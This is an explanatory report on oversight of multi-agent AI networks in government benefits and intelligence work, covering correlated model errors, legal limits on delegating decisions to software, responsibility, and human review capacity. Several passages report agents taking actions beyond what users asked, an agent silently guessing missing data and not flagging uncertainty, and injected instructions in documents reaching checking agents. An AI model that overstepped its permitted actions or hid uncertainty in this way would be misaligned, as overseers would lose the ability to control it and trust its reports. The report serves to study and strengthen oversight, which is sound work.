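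A draft that met the standards might read: "A fuel supplier without access to the naval base told a local newspaper that the ships might leave this month. A shipyard reports that one ship is under repair. We judge that a departure is unlikely. Our confidence is low because we have no source inside the base." This is four times as long, and every agent in the chain that aims for brevity will tend to remove the source details, conflicting evidence and confidence level that make it better.

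The checking agent has confirmed only that the draft uses a term from the scale and cites a source. It would have caught the invented exercise if it had compared the draft with the summary. To find the earlier changes, it would have had to go back to the newspaper article, and to find the missing shipyard report, it would have had to run a new search.

### One source by three routes

The search agent also returned two articles that repeat the first: a news agency's rewrite of the newspaper's story and a blog post that quotes the news agency. If the drafting agent counts all three as separate sources, it may write that "multiple sources" expect the ships to leave. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, where a claim from one source arrives by several routes and looks corroborated.

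The effect on a probability can be large. Suppose the analyst initially puts the chance of a departure at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report like the supplier's is three times as likely to appear if the ships are about to leave as if they are not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three, so after *n* reports they are

(1/4) × 3ⁿ

One report raises the probability to 43% (odds of 3 to 4). Three independent reports would raise it to 87% (odds of 27 to 4). The network counts one supplier three times, so it moves its judgment from "unlikely" to "very likely" on the directive's scale without any new evidence.

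The remedy is to trace each report to its origin and count the origins. Directive 206 supports this by calling for the most original source, and software can follow citations much faster than a person. Tracing fails when a rewritten story does not mention where it came from, though a shared oddity, such as the same misspelled ship's name, may still reveal the connection. Secrecy is a harder problem because two agencies may each be hiding the identity of the same informant, and neither will find out unless someone with access to both files compares them.

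A network can also create its own loop if the agency files the finished assessment in a database and, a month later, another search agent retrieves it as fresh evidence that the ships are leaving. The AI Village's missing mailing list survived in much the same way, because four agents' memories all came from one invented remark. An AI label on the filed assessment would help, because a harness could refuse to count a labelled document as a source and look up its original sources instead.

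### How much a second opinion adds

One analyst or model may misjudge even sound sources, so an agency may want several opinions. Suppose three judges answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Three identical judges always agree, so their majority is still right only 80% of the time.

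Real judges fall somewhere in between. If all three share a single judgment in a fraction *c* of cases and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right with probability

0.896 − 0.096*c*

When *c* is one half, this is 84.8%, so half of the benefit is gone.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. They studied over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

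| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The often-quoted 60% therefore comes from the smaller leaderboard, although both show a large overlap. Neither figure gives a value for *c*, because the measure does not include how often two models are wrong on the same question. Part of the overlap may also come from faulty tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions, and on seven of these at least 36 models gave the same answer. In some cases the test was at fault.

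Mixing models from different companies may only modestly help an agency get independent opinions. Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on errors more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and only 2 points on HELM. Most of the overlap in errors would remain if every model had a different maker. More accurate models also shared more errors, so the models an agency would most like to use are likely to be the least independent.

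Different brands may sell the same underlying model. On HELM, a Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Ellis has said that the CIA wants to use several vendors so that no single company can constrain it. That is a good reason to diversify, but it does more to protect the agency's supply of models than to make their answers independent.

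Forecasting is closer to intelligence work than multiple-choice tests are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

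That correlation overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (0 or 1) from the forecast. Two forecasters who always said about 50% for unrelated reasons would also have highly correlated errors, because both would be far too low whenever an event happened and far too high whenever it didn't. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common fault, since all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points, enough to turn a "roughly even chance" into "likely". The models are old, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect better models' errors to be more independent.

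Mixing models can also bring in less accurate ones. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time even when their errors are independent, so the agency would do better to use the best model alone.

Judges who start out independent can lose their independence by reading one another's answers. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, as before, but the second and third see the first one's answer and each adopts it half of the time. The majority is then right 82.4% of the time, compared with 89.6% if each judge commits to an answer before seeing any other. Unanimous answers are wrong 10% of the time, compared with about 1.5% when the judges are independent. The forecasting agents whose mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view show that this can happen in a real system.

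Blind voting is easy to implement, because the harness only has to withhold each model's answer from the others until all have answered. It keeps models from deferring to each other, but it doesn't prevent errors caused by shared training or a shared source. Three models that read the same mistranslated article will still all be wrong. The result should also include any minority answer. ODNI requires analysts to tell readers about significant differences in judgment, and a two-to-one split between models may be worth an analyst's time for the same reason.

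### Checking drafts by machine

The case for the CIA's plan to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards is strong where the standards are exact. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products, but software could check every draft before anyone outside the agency reads it. Ordinary code can find a likelihood term that is not on the scale, a confidence level in the same sentence as a likelihood, or a judgment without an endnote. A language model can do some things that code cannot, such as comparing a source's description with the original report, or noticing that a draft has changed last month's judgment without saying so. (Directive 203 requires an explanation of such changes.)

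Machine checking could also cover work that human reviewers rarely see. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered "do not travel with the document", but AI tools could record them. A reviewer could then see whether the shipyard report had come up. But a model can write three plausible alternatives on request that had no effect on its conclusion, so such a record is better evidence of what an agent read than of how it reasoned.

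The main objection is that the checker may share the drafter's faults. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This judge scored less accurate models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The inflation was often especially large for models from the judge's own company. The judge also scored more accurate models too low, because it marked their right answers as wrong where its own were mistaken. An agency that uses a weaker model to check a stronger one may therefore get false alarms as well as missed errors.

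The 60% figure gives a rough idea of what a checker might miss. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and approves the draft if the two answers match. If it is also wrong on half of the questions the drafter gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will approve 30% of the drafter's errors. Those are the errors a third model is most likely to share.

A draft can also follow every formal rule and still mislead, as the port assessment did with the word "likely". If agents and analysts learn that drafts pass when they look right, they may put their effort into the wording. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. An automatic pass mark could easily reward the same things.

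A better arrangement would use ordinary code to check the exact rules and have the checking model make its own estimate, as in a blind vote. The model would receive the analyst's question and the original sources, run its own search, and record a probability before seeing the draft. If the draft uses "likely" and the model's estimate is 30%, the analyst would see both, with the passages behind each. This takes more work than proofreading, so an agency might reserve it for major judgments.

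Agreement between the two models would still prove little until the agency knew how often they are wrong together. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring this for each pair of models against known answers. An intelligence agency can use old assessments whose outcomes are now clear, but the models may have read about those outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of his questions because all three models had been almost certain of the correct outcome, which suggests this had happened. The agency therefore needs questions whose answers became known only after both models were trained.

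## Legal compliance and responsibility for what agents do

A correct decision can still be unlawful if the person or system that made it had no legal power to do so. Suppose the housing network correctly finds that a tenant's income is over the limit and refuses the claim, but the legislation requires an officer to decide it and no officer did. A court could set the refusal aside. Checking a network's accuracy therefore does not establish whether it acted lawfully or who is responsible for what it did.

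### Whether software may use an official's power

The Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that in Britain, whoever holds a power must exercise it personally unless the law allows delegation. US and Australian law have much the same default rule. All three countries let officials rely on their staff, but on different legal grounds, none of which was designed for software.

The leading US case is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), known as *USTA II*. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their networks local telephone companies must share with competitors. The FCC passed some of those decisions to state regulators, and a federal appeals court ruled this unlawful. *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2021) explains the two distinctions the court drew. An official may normally delegate to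 a subordinate in the same agency, but needs express permission from Congress to delegate to an outsider. An agency may also get facts or advice from an outsider, but it must make the decision itself and not merely "rubber stamp" what it receives.

An agent fits neither category well. It resembles a subordinate in that the agency can configure it and switch it off, but legislators cannot question it and managers cannot discipline it. If a supplier runs the agent, it looks more like an outsider. The safest course for a US agency is probably to treat agents as sources of facts and advice. The records agent would gather facts, the assessment agent would recommend an outcome, and an officer would decide.

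A 2025 Supreme Court ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, supports this approach. The FCC sets a charge based on financial projections that a private company prepares. According to a passage quoted in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, the court upheld the arrangement because the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for non-binding advice.

British ministers hold far more powers than they could use in person. Under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case, a civil servant's decision in the minister's name is legally the minister's own, so no delegation takes place. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, doubts that the principle covers machines. In *Oladehinde*, a later deportation case, the judges required the decision to come from a person of suitable seniority for whom the minister accepts responsibility.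 Illingworth argues that before devolving a decision to software, a minister would at least have to be satisfied that its decisions were explicable, fair and unbiased. Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, also concludes that British delegation law faces serious challenges in accommodating algorithms, although it has become permissive about delegation between people.

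Parliament can settle the question by statute, as it did for many benefits in section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which lets a computer make a decision if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, points out that the Act long predates language models, and that a fully automated process with little oversight might show that nobody was responsible in the sense the Act requires. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, says the Department for Work and Pensions has maintained that it automates processing steps and not decisions. JUSTICE replied that those steps were causing significant errors in the decisions. The distinction would be even harder to maintain for an assessment agent, because its "step" is to work out whether the tenant qualifies.

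### Australia after *Pintarich* and Robodebt

Australian judges have considered whether a computer's output counts as a decision. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest that he had asked it to waive. An officer entered some details into a template, and the system produced a letter accepting A$839,115. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich borrowed money and paid, and the tax office later told him he still owed interest.

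In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court of Australia judges thought the tax office's letter naturally meant that the payment would clear the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against Pintarich, reasoning that a decision to waive the interest required both a conclusion and an outward act, and that no officer had reached a conclusion about the interest. The third, Justice Kerr, objected that an agency should not be able to disown a letter because its officer had meant something else. He also argued that the legal idea of a decision must adapt to decisions made without human thought. The majority expected cases like Pintarich's to be rare, but Kerr doubted this.

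The ruling creates a risk for anyone who relies on a network's output. If no officer has considered the claim but the assessment agent tells the tenant that it has succeeded, the agency might later argue that it never made an award, when the tenant may already have signed a lease.

Legislation can remove this risk too. Australian social security law allows computer programs to make decisions, according to Services Australia's guide to the law. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who prepare bills, treats express authority as necessary whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation. The bill must also nominate someone, usually a minister or senior official, whom the law will treat as having made the decision. Officials should take advice before automating anything that calls for judgement, such as whether a person has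 made reasonable efforts. By that standard, comparing a tenant's income with a fixed limit is a good candidate for automation, but deciding whether the tenant tried hard enough to find cheaper housing is not.

These precautions reflect the failure of Robodebt, a scheme that used tax data to accuse people of being overpaid benefits. It wrongly claimed that at least 450,000 people owed money, according to an article on independent MP Kate Chaney's website (2026). Santow and Sacher (2026) put the cost of addressing the injustice at about A$2 billion. In July 2023 a Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions.

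Reform has been slow. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, but in July 2026 it was still promising to develop a framework (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Chaney introduced her own bill in September, which the government was unlikely to support. Santow and Sacher criticised a government bill on disability support for allowing automated decisions with few safeguards. Australia therefore has clear advice for drafting each new law but no general statute on automated decisions.

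Britain is at an earlier stage. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions by public bodies. The commission considers judicial review "not well-suited" to scrutinising such decisions, according to Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects*.

### Whether an agent may pass the work on

An orchestrator that has only clerical tasks transfers no legal power when it divides them among sub-agents, just as a clerk transfers none by sharing out files. It is less clear whether dividing the work transfers power when the law allows software to decide claims. The statute may cover a computer program that an officer is responsible for, but it is harder to apply to a sub-agent that the orchestrator created a second ago, with instructions no officer has seen.

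*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, so the rule that restrains human agents from appointing sub-agents does not directly apply to it. The reason for the rule may be even stronger for software, which can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them. The paper proposes a legal instrument that specifies in advance whether an agent may delegate and within what scope. One person would be responsible for the orchestrator and, through it, for every agent below.

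This would give legal backing to narrowing permissions at each handoff. But narrowing permissions cannot create a power that the first person in the chain lacked. If the caseworker may only recommend an outcome, no agent below her can lawfully make the decision, however carefully the software restricts its access.

### Duties that apply at each step

**Privacy and data matching.** The US Privacy Act of 1974 forbids a federal agency to disclose a person's record without consent unless an exception applies, such as a compatible use that the agency has announced in advance. Amendments from 1988 require a written agreement for computer matching, in which agencies compare sets of records, for example to check who qualifies for a benefit. Before refusing or cutting a benefit because of a match, the agency must normally verify the information independently, notify the person and allow time to contest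 it. Having a second AI agent reread the first one's summary would be poor independent verification.

*Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) reports that Britain changed its data protection rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026. The new rules permit more decisions without human involvement, but people can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. In a network of agents, it is harder to tell whether a human was involved in a decision. For example, an officer who only corrects the spelling of a tenant's name as a case passes between agents has taken part in the process, but not in the decision to refuse the tenant.

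**Records.** The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) extended its advice to AI in August 2026 with *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which explains how to decide which inputs, outputs, data, audit trails and software count as federal records. Agencies may destroy those records only under a NARA-approved schedule. A message from the records agent to the orchestrator could count as a record even if no person read it, so an agency should not let its harness delete such messages automatically when a task ends.

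Under US administrative law, an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman imagines an overworked contracting official who reads an AI tool's fifty-page evaluation of bids, sees no obvious errors and adopts it. The file is longer than a human evaluation might have been, but nobody in the agency can explain why one bid won. Tillipman notes that officials have always relied on evaluation teams without repeating their work. But an official can question a human evaluator, whereas the supplier's licence may prevent anyone from examining how the tool weighed the evidence.

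A log that traces a refusal back to a cropped payslip would help an agency meet this duty, but the officer must still be able to explain why the tenant's income led to refusal under the rules in force. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adding a dossier on each AI system to the official record, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. It would also require a new legal process if a change to the model effectively changed the rule that the agency applies. For example, if an update made the assessment agent treat irregular earnings as regular income, thousands of tenants would face a different test without any amendment to the regulations.

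According to Counsel, UK benefits regulations entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal. An appeal is of little use if the reviewing officer asks the same network of agents to assess the same summary, so the officer needs the original payslips and the power to change the decision.

In the United States, Executive Order 12333 allows intelligence agencies to collect, keep and share information about US persons, mainly citizens and permanent residents, only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. An AI agent that finds an American's name in a foreign message therefore cannot pass it on merely because the next agent has a high enough clearance. The order also bars agencies from asking others to do what it prohibits, so an agency cannot avoid the limits by handing the task to a partner's AI agent.

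### When two lawful steps make an unlawful whole

In the housing case, the records agent is allowed to read the tenant's tax record to assess the claim, and it writes the income figure into the claim file. The agency also runs a debt agent, which is allowed to read claim files to find past overpayments of housing support. The debt agent reads the income figure and uses it to choose which tenants to pursue for an unrelated loan.

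Suppose the law lets the agency use tax data only to assess housing claims. The records agent had permission to read the tax record, and the debt agent had permission to open the file, so a check of each agent's permissions would find nothing wrong. But the agency broke the law by using tax data to collect a loan. To prevent this, the limit on how the tax figure may be used has to stay attached to the figure, and the debt agent's harness has to enforce it.

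A similar problem can arise with the power to decide. An officer may lawfully let one agent gather facts and another recommend an outcome. But the officer's screen might show only "Not eligible" and an approve button, and the officer might have 300 claims to decide in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each. The officer would formally decide every claim, but a court might well conclude that the agency was rubber-stamping the agent's recommendations.

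Robodebt worked in much this way, with simpler software. The scheme often estimated people's fortnightly earnings by dividing their annual income, as held by the tax office, by 26. Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. An accurate tax record and a division by 26 are both lawful, but entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income, so the average could not prove a debt.

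Intelligence law expressly prohibits one such combination. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows US agencies to target foreigners abroad without an individual warrant for each, but not as a way of targeting a particular person in the United States. If one agent selects a foreign engineer and another searches the engineer's messages for information about a cousin in Chicago, whether the operation is lawful depends on why the network chose the engineer, and that reason may not be recorded in either agent's log.

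But a combination of lawful steps is not automatically suspect. In *Consumers' Research*, the US Supreme Court rejected a lower court's holding that Congress's delegation to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the private company were unconstitutional together, even if neither was on its own. Anyone who challenges a network on similar grounds would need to identify a rule that the process as a whole breaks, such as a purpose limitation or a duty to decide in person.

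### What the US executive rules cover

The main rules on federal agencies' use of AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known by its number, M-25-21, sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that AI used to decide eligibility for federal benefits is high-impact. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it, assess its impact, have someone who did not help develop it review that assessment, and have a named individual sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, and give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

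Agencies had until April 2026 to document these safeguards or stop using the AI. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The safeguards do not bind the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, so the CIA's planned teams of agents are not subject to the safeguards. According to Caputo, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories, 445 of them high-impact.

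OMB's memorandum never mentions AI agents. It refers to AI systems, applications and "use cases", so an agency could divide a network into parts that each seem minor. OMB accepts that AI can contribute to a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. An agency might argue that the records agent only retrieves documents and the orchestrator only forwards messages, but in the payslip case those two agents lost the fact that mattered. The definition is broad enough to cover the whole housing network as one high-impact use, and that is clearly the better reading, but OMB does not state it explicitly.

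In December 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies for buying language models. The updated policies had to ensure that contracts required truthful and ideologically neutral models and that users had a way to report violations. Agencies could amend existing contracts later, but should do so before using any option to extend them. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it. It governs the models an agency buys, so it does little to settle what authority one AI agent may give another. M-25-21 still appears to be the main rule on how agencies use AI, and Caputo treats it as current in his 2026 article.

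### The European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Act is legally binding on both companies and public bodies. It classes AI that evaluates people's eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. A public body that uses such a system must assess its effect on fundamental rights, register its use, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security or defence.

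These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Like OMB, the EU regulates systems and has no separate rules for networks of agents. Its AI Act exempts some AI that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which could tempt an agency to classify the records agent separately. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their economic situation. An agency that builds a benefits network from a general-purpose model may also become the system's "provider" under the Act and take on the heavier duties of a manufacturer, which it could not leave to the company that supplied the model.

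In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework advises organisations to limit each agent's tools and autonomy, require human approval at significant points, and divide responsibilities among developers, deployers and users in advance. It also covers risks from interactions between agents. It fits a housing network much better than the American or European rules do, but it is voluntary, so a tenant could not rely on it to overturn a refusal.

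### Who should answer for the result

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this in 1980 as the "problem of many hands". He opposed simply blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, because both can excuse people who knew what was happening and could have acted. AI agents add more steps between officials and outcomes. Since nobody can sensibly punish an agent, an inquiry that traces a decision to one can also end without finding a person to hold responsible.

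The official who set the task could be held responsible. The caseworker started the network, has the legal authority, and is the person the tenant can find. But in the payslip case she saw only a clear refusal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators took much of the blame, although a light in their control room had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

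There is a stronger case for holding the system's owner responsible for errors like the payslip one, because the owner could have made the pay period a required field. Thompson later argued for paying more attention to the people who design and oversee organisations, which supports this view. But an owner may have inherited the system without a budget to fix it, and usually has no authority to decide a claim.

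Suppliers know the most about their models' faults and may change a model without an agency's knowledge. They should be held responsible for defects they conceal and for changes they promised to announce but didn't. But the supplier of a general-purpose model did not decide to leave the pay period off a housing form, and the agency cannot use a contract to transfer to the supplier the duty it owes the tenant. Tillipman recommends that agencies secure enough information to understand a tool's output and the practical ability to question or override it. She doubts that many agencies have the bargaining power to do so, since the government often buys AI on standard commercial terms.

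The remaining option is to assign responsibility to a role in advance, as *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes for the person above an orchestrator. The tenant then doesn't have to search through the network for someone to challenge. But the choice of role matters. Australia's drafters usually nominate a minister or someone senior, who can change the system but will know little about any one claim. OMB wants officials at the "lowest appropriate level" to accept risk, which makes approval faster but could leave a junior official answering for a system that superiors insisted on using.

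Elish's objection is strongest against a role that carries blame without control. An agency can meet much of it by separating legal authority, redress and blame, which tend to be merged when one person signs. The nominated official is the legal decision-maker, so that the tenant has a decision to appeal. The agency corrects the error and pays any compensation, whoever was at fault. Blame depends on what each person knew and could have changed, as in these versions of the payslip case.

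| What went wrong | Who could most readily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The handoff form did not require a pay period | System owner |
| An unannounced model update made guesses more common | Supplier |
| The screen showed that the pay period was missing, and the officer approved the refusal anyway | Caseworker |
| A target left 90 seconds for each claim, despite warnings | Senior managers |

More than one of these can be true of the same refusal, and the manager's fault does not excuse the supplier. Some harms fit none of them. For example, a scheduling agent can follow every instruction and still cause long waits for tenants with irregular earnings. No one has a duty to notice such harms unless the agency has made one official responsible for the results of the whole network, with the authority to change it.

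## How people supervise and stop many agents at once

An official can answer for the results of a whole network only if someone can see what the agents are doing and stop them. People can approve an action before it happens, watch the agents work and interrupt them, or review the results afterwards.

In the housing case, prior approval means that the harness holds each payment until an officer agrees to it. This gives the best protection against actions that nobody can undo, but the tenant has to wait for the officer. Amazon's agent service offers two versions of prior approval, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A person can confirm the proposed action, or take control, change the action's details and add information. Taking control would suit the claim with the cropped payslips, because the officer could enter the missing pay period.

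Under monitoring, agents carry on unless a supervisor steps in. This avoids delays, but the supervisor can only react after the agents have acted. If 200 agents each take 30 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a record or sending a letter, they take 100 a minute in total. If a supervisor needs three minutes to notice a fault and stop the network, the agents will have taken about 300 actions by then. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the person overseeing an agent is usually also using it to do their own work.

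Reviewing decisions afterwards can't prevent the first wrong decision about a tenant, but it can reveal patterns, such as long waits for people with irregular earnings. Even a small sample is informative. If 1% of claims contained an error that a reviewer would recognise, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The reviewer needs the original payslips, as does an officer hearing an appeal.

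### How many reviewers 200 agents need

The number of people needed to approve every consequential action is

reviewers = agents × actions per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

If 200 agents each take 30 actions an hour and each review takes two minutes, the agency would need 200 × 30 × 2 ÷ 60 = 200 full-time reviewers, one for every agent. If software sends only 2% of the actions to people, four reviewers can handle the resulting 120 reviews an hour. In practice the agency would need a few more, because requests arrive unevenly and people take breaks.

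Preventing harm then depends on how well the software sorts the actions, since nobody sees the other 5,880 before they happen. Suppose six of the 6,000 actions each hour would do harm. If the software sends five of them to reviewers, who catch four, two go ahead. If it sends only three, at least three go ahead, however good the reviewers are.

Reid and colleagues would have automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people handle any that are high-impact, irreversible, unusual or uncertain, or that affect someone outside the organisation. A benefits agency would have to apply these categories with care. Refusing a claim moves no money and can be reversed on appeal, so a simple rule might class it as safe, but the tenant could lose the flat before the appeal is decided. A test for uncertainty would not have caught the payslip error, because the assessment agent did not mark its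 guess as uncertain.

The sorting software may also need information beyond the action itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie elsewhere, as it did when the debt agent opened a claim file that contained tax data.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending people more actions to review can make a network less safe, because each routine approval uses up attention and makes the next one more automatic. In the example of the 200 agents, each reviewer handles 30 actions an hour whether the agency reviews everything or only 2%. Under full review, each reviewer sees a harmful action about once in 33 hours of work. With sorting, five of the 120 actions sent for review are harmful, so each reviewer sees more than one an hour and has a reason to keep looking.

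### Evidence on trust and fatigue

Reviewers fail in two well-known ways. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Approval fatigue sets in when people have answered so many requests that they stop reading them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most direct experiment with agents. A simulated agent carried out 18 everyday actions for 113 people without a software background, and seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action. A model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

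The standing rules gave the weakest protection. About 60% of the excessive actions went ahead under them, compared with roughly 46% under the model and 40% where people judged every action. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Eighteen actions are probably too few to tire anyone, so fatigue can't explain much of this. Many participants may not have noticed that an action exceeded the request, or may not have minded.

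Longer use seems to make people less careful. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. The user had switched approval off in 80 of these, and the prompt did not make the command's effect clear in 31, with some reports involving both. Since every report concerned something that went wrong, these figures do not show how often review works.

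Officials may judge an algorithm's advice better than the public does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 demographically similar people from nine countries. Each person identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. But they were volunteers completing a survey that took about 12 minutes, and the system only gave advice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well an officer would review agents' actions for approval late in the working day.

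*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers research on explaining AI's output to users, also gives some grounds for optimism. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and much stronger among paid online workers with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen with one button for "yes" and a long form for "no" would encourage the same behaviour.

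People may become worse at reviewing agents' work as the agents improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people wrongly trusted automation more often when its accuracy was consistent than when it varied. They also describe the opposite mistake, made in 1988 when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. An agency that warns its officers only against trusting agents could lead them to reject correct output more often.

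None of these studies followed officials through weeks of approving the actions of many agents, which is the evidence a benefits agency most needs. The experiments and interviews about agents involved members of the public and software practitioners, and the study with future officers involved advice on a single task.

### Load limits, planted errors and agents that check agents

An agency can limit each reviewer's workload. Reid and colleagues suggest a maximum load for each level of risk, along with measures such as the age of the queue, the time spent on each request and how often reviewers overrule the agents. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system slows down, pauses less urgent agents or brings in more reviewers. But all of these take time or money, and managers can avoid them by changing the sorting rule so that fewer actions reach a person. The queue would then look under control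 while more of the harmful actions went through without human review. The person who sets the sorting rule should therefore not be judged on the queue.

An agency can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting cases with known faults among the real ones, such as a payment to the wrong account, and counting how many the reviewers catch. The harness must block the planted action even if a reviewer approves it. Small tests give only rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted faults, or 80%, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 92%. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, and the test covers only faults that somebody thought of. Reid and colleagues suggest also using past cases, which experts first judge with plenty of time and reviewers then judge at their normal speed.

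Agents can check other agents faster than any person can. In October 2026, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that leading AI companies now relied almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests because there was so much data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). But a checking agent may share the errors of the agent it checks, and an instruction hidden in a document such as a tenancy agreement could reach both.

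Agents' checks are still useful as a first pass, provided that people examine a random share of what the agents clear. Reid and colleagues also advise having people make some decisions from the beginning, because caseworkers who only approve finished assessments would gradually lose the skill to notice a bad one.

### Stopping a network that is already at work

Suppose a supervisor discovers that the housing network is paying some tenants twice. The platform first stops giving the orchestrator new claims and blocks it from starting more sub-agents. If the platform only ended the orchestrator's process, the existing sub-agents could keep working with nothing directing them. Reid and colleagues call such sub-agents "orphaned instances".

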